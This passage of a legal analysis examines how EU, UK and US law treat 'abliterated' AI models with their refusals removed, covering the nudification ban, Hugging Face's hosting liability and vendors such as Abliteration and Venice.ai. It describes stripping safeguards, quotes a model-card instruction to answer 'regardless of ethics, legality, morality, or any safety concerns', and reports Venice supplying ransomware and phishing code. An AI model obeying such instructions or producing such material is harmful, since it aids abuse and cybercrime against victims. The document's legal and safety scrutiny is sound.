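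If the AI Act did impose duties on people who strip a model's safeguards, it would make little difference for most models, because a modifier's duties cover only the modification. Someone who published an abliterated 27-billion-parameter model under an open licence would need a copyright policy and a summary of the data used for the change, and abliteration uses hardly any data. The consequences would be severe for a model with systemic risk. The modifier would have to notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risks of a model that appeals to users mainly because its safeguards are gone.

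Some experts would prefer a test based on behaviour. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) warns that the computing test may miss modifications that need little computing power but greatly affect a model's risks. It cites Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who consider a modification substantial if it substantially changes the model's behaviour or risk profile. Their examples include "jailbreaking via parameter manipulation", which fairly describes abliteration. Endal and colleagues, who work in legal compliance, suggest that a business could assume it has a provider's duties whenever a change clearly alters a model's behaviour or risk profile, even below the threshold. A producer who followed that advice would prepare a provider's documents for every abliterated model.

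A test based on a model's behaviour would suit the problem better but would be harder to apply. A modifier can estimate how much computing power the work will need before starting, whereas measuring behaviour requires an agreed set of prompts and cut-off. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, so a test based only on refusal rates might cover a company that only wanted to improve its customer-service bot. The Commission expects few modifiers to meet its computing threshold at present and has said that its approach may change with the technology. It does not appear to have revised the guidelines since July 2025.

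The guidelines concern only the AI Act, so a producer who is not a provider may still be liable under other EU laws, such as the rules on defective products.

### The ban on nudification systems

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added nudification to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Nobody may market or use an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The regulation also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, with an exception for activities that national law permits, such as authorised testing.

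These bans cover only some of the systems that could produce such material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the conditions. A provider breaks the ban if producing the material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without "significant technical modification". A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

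The law avoids most of the faults that xAI finds in Minnesota's. It applies only where consent is missing, does not cover bikini pictures or cartoonish images, and allows a general-purpose image generator to stay on the market if the provider has adequate safeguards in place. According to the European Parliament and Council, these could include cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse, and filtering prompts or outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

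Refusal training can therefore be part of what makes an image generator legal, and someone who removes it takes on a serious risk. Suppose a producer strips the safeguards from an image generator and publishes it as a ready-to-run program. People will foreseeably use it to undress women in photographs, and nothing in the program prevents them. If the producer acted commercially, it would probably break the ban even if it advertised the program for painting landscapes. Britain's section 99 probably would not cover that producer. An open-source licence would not help in the EU, because the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices.

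An abliterated model that only writes text falls outside the ban on intimate material, which covers images, video, audio and similar content. It would ordinarily fall outside the ban on child abuse material too, because the EU's definition of that material is mostly visual.

### Weights, uploaders and hubs

Both bans apply to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from AI models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article on scope, which lists providers of AI systems separately from providers of general-purpose AI models. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A file of weights has no interface, so on an ordinary reading neither ban covers it. An adapter is even less like a system because it does nothing on its own.

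Some evidence counts against this reading. When the European Parliament and Council discuss what a provider can reasonably do about misuse, they mention open-source releases. Two of the safeguards they suggest, data cleaning and refusal training, also work by shaping the weights. They evidently expected the ban to cover some products that people download. But developers also release complete programs as open source, so this does not establish that the ban covers weights released on their own. A regulator would have a much easier case against a package that includes its own interface, or against one of the Hugging Face Spaces that digitally undress people in a browser.

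*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) also recommended in October that the new rules extend to the misuse of open-weight models and to "gateway" sites, which link to nudification tools. Its authors searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. That count includes old search results whose images may be gone or may never have existed, and only eight members, all women, had manipulated images online at the time. Gateway sites listed 22 members, with a link to a nudification tool beside each politician's biography or portrait.

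If a court treated weights as a system, the uploader who developed them would be the obvious provider, though a hobbyist might again deny acting commercially. A man who uses a model at home to make fake nude images of a colleague may also escape the Act, because its definition of a deployer (someone who uses a system) excludes personal, non-professional activity. Prosecutors would have to rely on national criminal law.

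A hub that only stores someone else's file did not develop it, so it is not the provider. Its duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A hub that offered an undressing application under its own name would be in a very different position.

The phrase "significant technical modification" matters more to base developers. A company that releases an image generator with good safeguards is not responsible for what people do after modifying it significantly, but no court appears to have decided whether abliteration is significant. Abliteration takes minutes and very little computing, which suggests that it is not, but it also rewrites the weights and defeats a main safeguard. If a court decided that it was significant, the base developer would not be responsible for what people did with the altered model. Yet under the one-third test, the same edit is too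 small to make whoever performed it a provider of that model. Both results could hold because the two rules serve different purposes, and nobody would then be answerable under the Act for publishing the stripped weights.

The European Commission's 2 December press release, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, announced draft guidelines on the ban and invited comments until 8 January 2027. The final guidelines could settle how the Commission will treat downloadable weights, but a court could disagree.

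Criminal law may eventually cover some of these models. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from an international network of hotlines for reporting abuse material, explains that EU negotiators reached a provisional deal in June to revise the directive on child sexual abuse. The revision would cover AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce such material, much as Britain's section 72 will. The EU must still adopt the revised directive formally, and member states must then write it into national law.

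### The AI Office's powers and record

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that its AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

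The AI Office can demand information from a model's provider, test the model and ask for measures to reduce its risks, including a recall. A recall would not remove existing copies of an open-weight model. The Commission can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because these powers apply only to providers, they probably do not cover the producer of an abliterated model.

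Fines under the nudification ban are higher, at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever figure is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million would pay at most €70,000. The European Commission says that people can also complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court, which may matter more to a victim than the size of the fine.

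National authorities will handle many cases involving altered models. The AI Office supervises a system if it and its underlying general-purpose model come from the same corporate group, or if it is part of one of the largest online platforms or search engines. If someone unconnected to Stability AI builds an undressing program from one of its models, the case would normally go to a national authority, which would first have to identify that person.

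The AI Office does not appear to have taken public action against anyone for altering a model. On the day the nudification ban took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the availability of nudification apps. It explained that app stores are often the main way people reach these apps, and that search engines are another. However, people can download an adapter from a model hub without using an app store.

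## The AI Forensics tests and the EU's rules for hosts

Some of Hugging Face's Spaces let people digitally undress someone in a photograph from a web browser, without downloading an adapter. AI Forensics published its tests of these Spaces in July 2026. Hugging Face's liability in Europe for the Spaces and for the weights it stores depends mainly on the Digital Services Act (DSA).

### What AI Forensics tested

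AI Forensics first looked for safeguards. On 25 June it collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their output for explicit material, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. According to Senator Hassan's Joint Economic Committee letter, AI Forensics reviewed nearly 500 Spaces, so only about 15 had any moderation. Most of those used a filter that comes with Stable Diffusion.

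Missing filters matter mainly if the models can make nude images, so the researchers tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest. They gave each model the same plain, six-word request to make a woman topless, using an AI-generated picture to avoid harming anyone. Seven of the nine models complied. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, points out that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request. According to WIRED, the models were mostly presented as general image editors, not as nudifiers.

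To find out what people ask for, AI Forensics also put up image-editing Spaces of its own, which returned an error message to every request. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A second language model classified 73% of them as sexual, and researchers checked some of the results by hand. Users sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture in 83% of the sexual requests, and targeted a minor in 6.7%. Few of the people pictured were famous.

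These results cover popular Spaces, not all 1.5 million on the site, and nine models is a small sample. The 3% figure depends on a language model's reading of each Space's code, which could miss a safeguard built into the underlying model. AI Forensics calls 73% a lower bound because it did not advertise its Spaces as sexual. It may be a lower bound for Spaces that do advertise nudity, but not for image editors generally. Someone with a holiday photo to fix can use Gemini, while someone Gemini refuses has to go elsewhere. That person may also reword a failed request and so appear in the data twice. AI Forensics also does not know how many of the pictures showed real people.

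AI Forensics sent Hugging Face its findings before publication and incorporated some of the company's comments. WIRED wrote that Hugging Face had not answered its questions about moderation, but Hassan's letter relies on WIRED for the company's admission of a "gap" and its claim that it could not filter the whole platform. Hugging Face may have replied to WIRED after the article first appeared.

*Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, August 2026) responds to the argument that nobody can moderate Spaces because they run whatever code users write. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83% use Gradio, a toolkit that lets other programs send requests automatically. A testing program can therefore send these Spaces a photograph and check whether the result is sexual and still shows the same face. The method relies on an arbitrary threshold for likeness and misses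 fakes of celebrities made without an input picture. It tests each Space once and does not filter every request, so Hugging Face could be right that filtering is impractical. But testing would be enough for the company to identify which Spaces to remove.

### The exemption and its limits

Article 6 of the DSA exempts a hosting service from liability for illegal content if it does not know about the content or acts promptly on finding out. In a claim for damages, a host also loses this exemption if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. If a host loses the exemption, a claimant or prosecutor must still show that it broke some other law.

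A host can also lose the exemption by playing an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. The EU's Court of Justice held in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021) that automatically indexing and recommending uploads does not amount to such a role, so Hugging Face's rankings are probably safe. Running a Space is riskier, as it is under American and British law, because Hugging Face's own computers generate the images. No court appears to have decided the point.

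Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to search for illegal activity. A regulator therefore cannot order Hugging Face to check whether every uploaded model refuses harmful requests. Under Article 7, Hugging Face does not lose the exemption merely because it chooses to search in good faith.

Courts can still order a host to block copies of a particular item. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician, the Court of Justice allowed orders covering identical posts, and equivalent ones if the host does not have to assess each one itself. Hugging Face could find exact copies of an adapter automatically. A compressed or merged copy is a different file, and deciding whether it is equivalent may require the kind of judgement the court did not want to impose on hosts.

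### Which duties and which regulator

Hugging Face shows its users' files to the public, which makes it an "online platform" with further duties. It must handle appeals, give priority to reports from approved organisations called trusted flaggers, suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and publish figures on its moderation. Small firms, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff, are exempt from most of these duties, but Hugging Face is almost certainly too big to qualify.

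The heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Above that threshold, the European Commission takes over supervision from national regulators such as France's Arcom (Bada, 2026, *Bruxelles s'apprête à classer ChatGPT et Roblox parmi les plateformes à risque*). On 31 August, Lellouche (2026) reported in *L'Europe classe ChatGPT parmi ses services les plus surveillés* that the Commission had designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as services in this category. Hugging Face does not appear to be on the list of designated services.

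If Hugging Face were designated as one of the largest services under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Commission would have a much better tool against dangerous models. The largest services must assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, including risks to people's fundamental rights, and some of those risks come from legal material. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission relied on these duties when it opened an investigation of X in January 2026 over Grok's nude images. The Commission could ask Hugging Face to test its most popular Spaces without first establishing that any of them was illegal.

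For now, a national regulator is responsible for supervising Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York, a French subsidiary and an office in Paris. If its main EU establishment is in France, the French regulator, Arcom, supervises it. If it has no EU establishment under the Act, the regulator in the country where it has appointed a legal representative does. The responsible country is most likely France. National regulators can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, the same maximum that the European Commission can impose on the largest platforms.

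### Can a model be illegal content?

The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, either "in itself or in relation to an activity". An advertisement for counterfeit shoes is illegal content even if the picture in it is harmless, because selling the shoes is illegal. The DSA does not itself decide what is illegal, so anyone who complains about a model has to find another law that forbids the file or forbids offering it. As under Britain's offences, it is not enough that a model can produce something illegal.

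An ordinary abliterated text model is therefore probably legal to host. The closest EU law is a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems. It requires member states to punish people who intentionally distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking, if they intend it to be used for that. In 2009, Germany's Constitutional Court held that a similar German offence does not cover a tool with lawful uses merely because criminals can use it too. Under that reading, most of the abliterated models on Hugging Face would not be covered. The GLM-5.3 derivative that dealignai promotes with examples of ransomware is more likely to be covered, but Hugging Face would have to work out what its makers intended.

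Laws on sexual deepfakes are of limited use against an adapter that undresses people in images. Shultz (2026) notes in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* that the offence Italy created in October 2025 targets the person who spreads an image, not the tools that made it. A 2024 EU directive requires every member state to criminalise publishing such images, but it too is about images rather than tools. Someone who publishes an adapter might be guilty of assisting a particular crime if a prosecutor could connect the adapter to it.

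The EU's ban on nudification systems, in force since 2 December, is more useful against Spaces. The DSA's definition of illegal content includes any breach of EU law, so a Space that digitally undresses people without their consent probably now qualifies, at least if its maker offers it commercially. The ban did not yet apply when AI Forensics ran its tests in June, and it probably still does not cover an adapter that someone uploads on its own.

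Data protection law offers a better argument if the adapter is made to depict a particular woman. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai, and noted that 20 photographs can be enough to train one. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in December 2024 that a model designed to provide data about the people it was trained on contains personal data. Its example was a model tuned to mimic someone's voice, and the same reasoning seems to apply to an adapter tuned to reproduce someone's face. If the producer had no legal basis for using the woman's photographs, the adapter would be illegal content even if nobody had made a nude picture with it.

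Some image models can also reproduce pictures from their training data, which may include child abuse images. Courts in two copyright cases have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts produced them nearly word for word. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not a copy of the photographs used to train it. If a criminal court adopted the Munich reasoning, a model that could reproduce an abuse image would be much like an encoded file of that image, and Hugging Face would have to delete the model once it learned that the model could do this.

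This is difficult to prove because anyone who prompts the model to test it may commit a crime by producing the image. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes examining a model's parameters and internal processing for signs that someone fine-tuned it on such images, without generating any. The approach still needs controlled experiments. Even if it works, it would show what the model was trained on, but not necessarily that the model can reproduce a given picture.

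### One complaint, from notice to appeal

Article 16 requires every host to provide an easy electronic way to report illegal content. A notice should give the file's exact address, explain why the file is illegal, include the sender's name and email, and state a good-faith belief that the notice is accurate. For example, if a woman in Lyon finds an adapter on Hugging Face that carries her name and makes nude pictures of her, she could write that the producer trained it on her photographs without permission.

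Hugging Face's ordinary reporting tool opens a public discussion, which few victims would want. Hassan asked in the letter how a person depicted in such images can notify the company. A bad reporting system can itself break the DSA. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content required too many steps.

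Hugging Face must confirm receipt and then decide promptly, carefully and objectively, but the Act sets no deadline in days. A notice gives the company actual knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Her complaint probably meets that standard if the file name contains her name and the word "nude". A complaint that an abliterated text model breaks the directive on hacking tools probably does not meet it, so Hugging Face could leave that model up and keep its exemption.

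Knowledge can also come from outside the official form, for instance from a list of links like the one Transformer sent in 2025.

If Hugging Face removes the adapter, Article 17 requires it to give the producer a statement of reasons that identifies the law or content policy rule the file broke. It must also send the statement, without personal data, to the Commission's public database. If the account Audnai belongs to someone in the EU, Hugging Face owed that person an explanation for deleting the "offensive cyber" model in October, even though it gave none to journalists.

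If Hugging Face instead rejects the notice, the woman has six months to appeal to the company for free, and the company can't leave the decision entirely to software. The producer has the same right to appeal if Hugging Face removes the adapter. Either of them can then go to an independent dispute body, which normally decides within 90 days and charges the user little or nothing, but its decision does not bind Hugging Face. The woman can also sue, or complain to Arcom that the company mishandled her notice.

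Reporting works fairly well for ordinary content. Point de Contact, a French organisation that reports illegal material to online services, states in its *Rapport de Transparence 2025* (2026) that more than nine in ten of the items it reported are now inaccessible. Excluding items reported to one company, OVHcloud, lowers the figure to about seven in ten. Most of the reports concerned sexual violence, which moderators can recognise much more easily than a harmful model.

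Shultz argues that takedown rules cannot prevent abuse when people make the images at home with downloaded tools. This is right about notices against images. A notice against the adapter would come before the next person downloads it, though it would not affect existing copies. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) gives some reason to think such notices would help. It found that sexual AI video comes disproportionately from a few models, and that a few sites, including Civitai, distribute most of the altered versions.

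### Does *Russmedia* remove the exemption?

In *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice held that a host cannot use the exemption to avoid its own duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). On a Romanian classifieds site, somebody had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

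The court treated the site's operator as a controller of the woman's data, meaning one of those who decide why and how to use it. The operator published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms let it copy, alter and pass on what users posted. It therefore had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, check that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's explicit consent, and refuse the advertisement if not. The court did not regard these duties as general monitoring.

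The case concerned an older directive, but the DSA also leaves data protection law intact, so the result would probably be the same today. Whether the ruling applies to Hugging Face depends first on whether the company is a controller of the data in its users' uploads. A claimant would stress that Hugging Face organises and promotes models as part of its business and lets people publish under pseudonyms. Hugging Face would reply that it stores files on its users' behalf and has no purpose of its own for them. The answer could depend on the rights it reserves in its terms of service.

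If Hugging Face is a controller, *Russmedia* would matter most for sexual adapters of named people. The GDPR gives special protection to data about a person's sex life, and the court held that this includes false information. A page offering nude pictures of a named woman could well qualify. Hugging Face would then have to identify such pages and check that the person had consented before the pages went online, instead of waiting for a complaint. An adapter labelled only with a name would be harder to detect. An abliterated text model would rarely fall under this rule, since removing refusals adds no information about anybody.

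The court also required the site to take security measures against the copying of sensitive advertisements to other sites. That requirement is hard to apply to a model hub, which exists so that people can copy its files. A later court might therefore limit *Russmedia* to classified advertising, or conclude that a hub must not publish such adapters at all. No court appears to have applied the ruling to a model hub.

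### Complaints since July

France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred AI Forensics' findings to the Commission, Arcom and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content online (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). On 30 July the Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the DSA and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). Neither the Commission nor Arcom appears to have announced formal proceedings against Hugging Face since then.

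On 2 December, the Commission sent questions about nudification apps to services that it supervises directly as very large platforms or search engines. Unless Hugging Face is designated as one, a DSA case against it would normally fall to Arcom. AI Forensics' tests would not be enough to prove that case, because they measured what Spaces can do, not how Hugging Face responds to notices. AI Forensics also expressly drew no legal conclusions. Its automated detector could produce better evidence. If the group used it to find Spaces that undress people and sent their addresses to Hugging Face, and the Spaces stayed online, Arcom could ask the company why it had not removed them.

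## Companies that sell de-aligned models

Hugging Face's best defences in Europe and the United States depend on someone else having supplied the model. A company that sells access to a de-aligned model can rarely use these defences, because it chose the model, removed the refusals or paid someone to do so, and runs the result on its own computers. Abliteration and Venice.ai both work this way, though only Venice's model is also available to download.

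### Abliteration

Abliteration, the Palo Alto start-up that launched its version of GLM-5.3 in August, sells access through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to its model. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company does not offer the altered weights for download. *abliterated-model*, a product page for an earlier model, lists a price of about $5 per million tokens, and its footer names the business as Social Keyboard, Inc.

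The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, is aimed at security testers, content moderation teams, machine learning researchers, and defence and government users. A moderation team, for example, may want thousands of abusive messages to train a filter, and most models refuse to write them. The company has also reported strong demand from people who test whether an attacker could trick AI agents like those banks use into doing something unauthorised.

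Abliteration leaves most safeguards to its customers. Its Policy Gateway, which costs extra, checks each request against the customer's rules and allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates it. The sample policy in *Developer-Controlled Security AI* allows a security team to generate exploits but escalates requests for templates for tricking people. A bank could use the gateway to control how its staff use the model, but a criminal could buy access without it.

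The company requires customers to have written permission for any system they test, and says it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts. But by default it keeps no record of prompts or answers, and it does not routinely check who its customers are. If the criminal who locked the clinic's records had used this service, investigators might find little beyond billing data and request times. Abliteration considers identity checks a poor way to tell legitimate use from abuse. A verified name does not reveal what someone intends, but a customer who has given a real name has more reason to fear being caught.

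On 23 October Abliteration launched a cheaper model based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which it said was for "product owners and defenders". Researchers had just disclosed two major flaws in PHP, which runs roughly seven in ten websites, and developers were still rushing to fix them (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*).

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that it was "alarming" for American companies to sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation, Gizmodo reported when the GLM-5.3 version came out. Investor Ejaaz Amahadeen predicted a grey market in effectively jailbroken models. Something like an open market already exists. For example, AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers customers a single connection to abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek from several competing providers.

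Few people have a computer that could run the full GLM-5.3. Abliteration gives everyone else a way to use an abliterated version for a few dollars, which weakens a defense the company could raise, that anyone can download one for free.

### Venice.ai

Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, according to the 10a Labs study *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. They include closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as several that Venice advertises as uncensored. To make one of the uncensored models, Venice commissioned the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of de-aligned models, to adapt Mistral Small, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

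The Dolphin team's Hugging Face model card, *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition*, describes the aim as "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B". A sample instruction on the card tells the model to answer "regardless of ethics, legality, morality, or any safety concerns". Venice made this model the default for all its users. Dolphin and Venice later produced a second model, for role play, which is described in Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*.

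Unlike Abliteration's models, the Mistral derivative was also released for download, and Hugging Face users published 73 converted or compressed copies of it. 10a Labs found 77 projects on GitHub that use either the model or Venice's API, including at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. Venice can cut off projects that use its API, but not those that run a copy of the weights.

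OpenRouter, which resells access to models, reports a refusal rate of 2.2% for the Venice model and 71% for Claude in its announcement *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop*. The figures are promotional, but they show what the sellers think customers want.

Venice has a filter, called "Safe Venice", but Dataconomy reports that paying users can turn it off. Chat histories stay in the user's browser, not on Venice's servers. In *Unleashed AI*, Taylor describes tests by Certo, a phone security company, which asked Venice for a phishing email, a keylogger, ransomware and an Android app that secretly records audio. Venice supplied all four, adding a warning about ethical use to the ransomware. Taylor also found people recommending the service on hacking forums. Certo sells protection against spyware, and Taylor calls the code functional without describing any attempt to run it, so the tests are good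 evidence that Venice will comply with such requests but weaker evidence that it makes an attacker more capable.

The Dolphin card compares the model to a knife or a gun and makes users responsible for whatever they generate. But as Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes, model cards are not enforceable contracts.

### Why a vendor is more exposed than a hub

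If the clinic sued a vendor in the United States, Section 230 would probably not protect the vendor, because the vendor's own model generated the ransomware. A hub that runs a model someone else uploaded could argue that it did not make the model. That argument would be harder for Abliteration, which says it altered GLM-5.3 itself, and for Venice, which paid for its Mistral derivative.

The European and British hosting exemptions were not written for answers that a service generates itself. Under the AI Act, a vendor may also be the provider of the finished system, even if removing the refusals took too little computing power to make the vendor the provider of the model.

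A vendor also has more opportunities to be careless, because it can limit new accounts and cut off a customer who is plainly attacking a hospital, and a court could reasonably ask why it did not. Abliteration advertises its GLM-5.3 model for "offensive cyber", which gives a claimant some evidence of what it expected customers to do, though its insistence on authorised testing suggests otherwise. The clinic would still have to prove that the attacker used this vendor's model, which is difficult if nobody kept the prompts.

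Most of the new criminal and regulatory bans matter more to Venice than to Abliteration, whose models produce only text. According to 10a Labs, Venice also sells two image models for sexual content. The EU and British rules on intimate images would be relevant if customers could use these models to make fake nudes of real people.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* calls for legal obligations to extend to "inference providers", the companies that run models for others. These obligations wouldn't cover people who run a model at home, but a regulator could enforce them fairly easily. A vendor has a bank account, a payment processor and customers who would notice if it disappeared, whereas many of the thousand or more producers on Hugging Face are known only by a username.

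### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 will give European victims another claim against vendors. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 law it replaces, which does not clearly treat software as a product. Abliteration's current models therefore probably fall under the old law, but a version it launches in Europe in 2027 would fall under the new one.

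Under the directive, as under strict product liability in the United States, the claimant need not prove carelessness. The directive treats software as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet, so it covers a vendor's hosted model. Whether it covers a file of weights is less certain. Its recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book or a program's source code, and an uploader could argue that weights are information too, although the recitals also count AI systems as software.

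A hobbyist who uploads an abliterated model for free is probably not liable. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and putting such software in an open repository does not by itself make the activity commercial. The hobbyist could lose this protection by charging for early access, or by requiring personal data in exchange for the files unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds the free model into a paid product, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in the model.

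A vendor is a manufacturer if it develops a product, has someone else make it, or markets it under its own name. Venice would qualify even though the Dolphin team did the work. A business also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies the result.

A modification is substantial if product safety law classes it as such. Where that law sets no threshold, the change must make the product more dangerous, or dangerous in a new way, and must alter its performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. Removing refusals easily meets the requirement about danger, but may not meet the one about foresight. If Z.ai's risk assessment had predicted that people would strip GLM-5.3's refusals, a business that did so could argue that the change was foreseen and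 therefore not substantial. This argument would not help a vendor that sells the model under its own brand, because it would be a manufacturer anyway.

A claimant would find it hardest to prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Abliteration would argue that its model does exactly what the company promises, and that a knife is not defective just because someone was stabbed with it. The test is what the public at large, not just the buyer, may expect, and it takes account of reasonably foreseeable use. But the recitals extend this only to misuse that is "not unreasonable", such as a machine operator losing concentration. Writing ransomware is much less reasonable than that, so the vendor would probably win if a criminal had misused a text model.

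A user whom the model harmed directly might have a stronger claim. NPR quotes a warning that an unrestricted chatbot could lead an isolated person down "a darker path". If a model encouraged someone in a crisis to attempt suicide, it would be much harder to compare the model to a knife that worked as intended. Abliteration blocks text about self-harm, which suggests that it foresaw this danger.

Claims over image generators could be stronger still. An image service that breaks the EU's ban on nudification systems arguably lacks the safety that the law requires. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, but the claimant would first have to persuade the court that the ban is such a rule.

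Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for professional purposes.

The clinic therefore could not recover anything for its locked records. A patient injured by the delay, or a family whose photographs the same ransomware had destroyed, could claim if they proved a defect. A woman in a fake nude picture would have to show medically recognised psychological harm, because an invasion of privacy is not enough by itself.

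If a claimant proves that a defective model helped cause the damage, the vendor can't reduce its liability because a criminal also caused it. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product. The vendor also can't exclude liability in its terms of service. A court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, but only evidence it has, so a policy of not storing prompts could make a claim harder to prove.

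**A hub with paid plans** does not become the manufacturer of every upload just because some customers pay for private storage or faster computers. The directive can make distributors liable if a victim can't find a responsible manufacturer or importer in the EU and the distributor fails to identify one, or its own supplier, within a month. For an online platform, this applies only if consumers can buy from traders there and the platform presents the product as its own or as under its control. A free download from a hobbyist would not meet these conditions. If Hugging Face charged for access to an abliterated model under its own brand, it would be a vendor like any other. Renting a computer to a customer who chooses the model is closer to providing storage than to selling a model.

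### What licences forbid

A base developer can forbid people to remove its model's refusals. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.3 prohibits intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures, which clearly covers abliteration. Google's policy for Gemma 3 prohibits attempts to override or circumvent "safety filters". This covers abliteration less clearly, because a trained refusal is part of the model and not a filter around it, but the policy also prohibits deliberately making the model behave in ways that break the policy's other rules. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) binds anyone who uses or distributes its technology, including people who run the weights on their own machines.

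Permissive licences contain no such rule. The MIT licence only requires people to keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they changed. Mistral published the base model for Venice's derivative, *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition*, under Apache 2.0, and the hosting site Featherless lists the same licence for the derivative. GLM-5.3's licence also allows commercial reuse. Therefore, neither vendor needed the original developer's permission.

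Google switched to the Apache 2.0 licence for Gemma 4. Weidmann told the Financial Times about removing that model's guardrails within 90 minutes of its release, according to a client alert from the law firm Akerman. The Apache licence gives Google no obvious ground to object.

Usually only the developer can enforce a model's licence. The clinic is not a party to Meta's agreement with a producer, so it can't sue if the producer breaches it. A hub can remove a model for breaking the developer's terms, but the licence does not oblige it to. Even the developer may have trouble enforcing the licence against redistributors, because a contract binds only those who accept it, and somebody who downloads a compressed Llama from a third account may never have seen Meta's terms. If copyright applied to weights, it would be much more useful to Meta, because it does not depend on acceptance.

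### Whether weights have copyright

No American court appears to have decided whether a developer owns copyright in a model's weights. That question is separate from whether the weights contain copies of other people's books or pictures. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that copyright rewards originality, not effort, so the cost of training a model is irrelevant. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and no person chooses the value of any weight.

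Meta could reply that copyright protects its weights because its staff chose the training data and wrote examples of how the model should answer, much as a photographer chooses a scene without placing each dot of ink. The argument is reasonable, but a viewer can see a photographer's choices in the picture, and it is hard to point to anything in several billion weights that expresses an engineer's choice. The producer of an abliterated model has an even weaker claim, since an automated program may have made the whole change. That producer probably could not use copyright to stop redistributors from copying the model.

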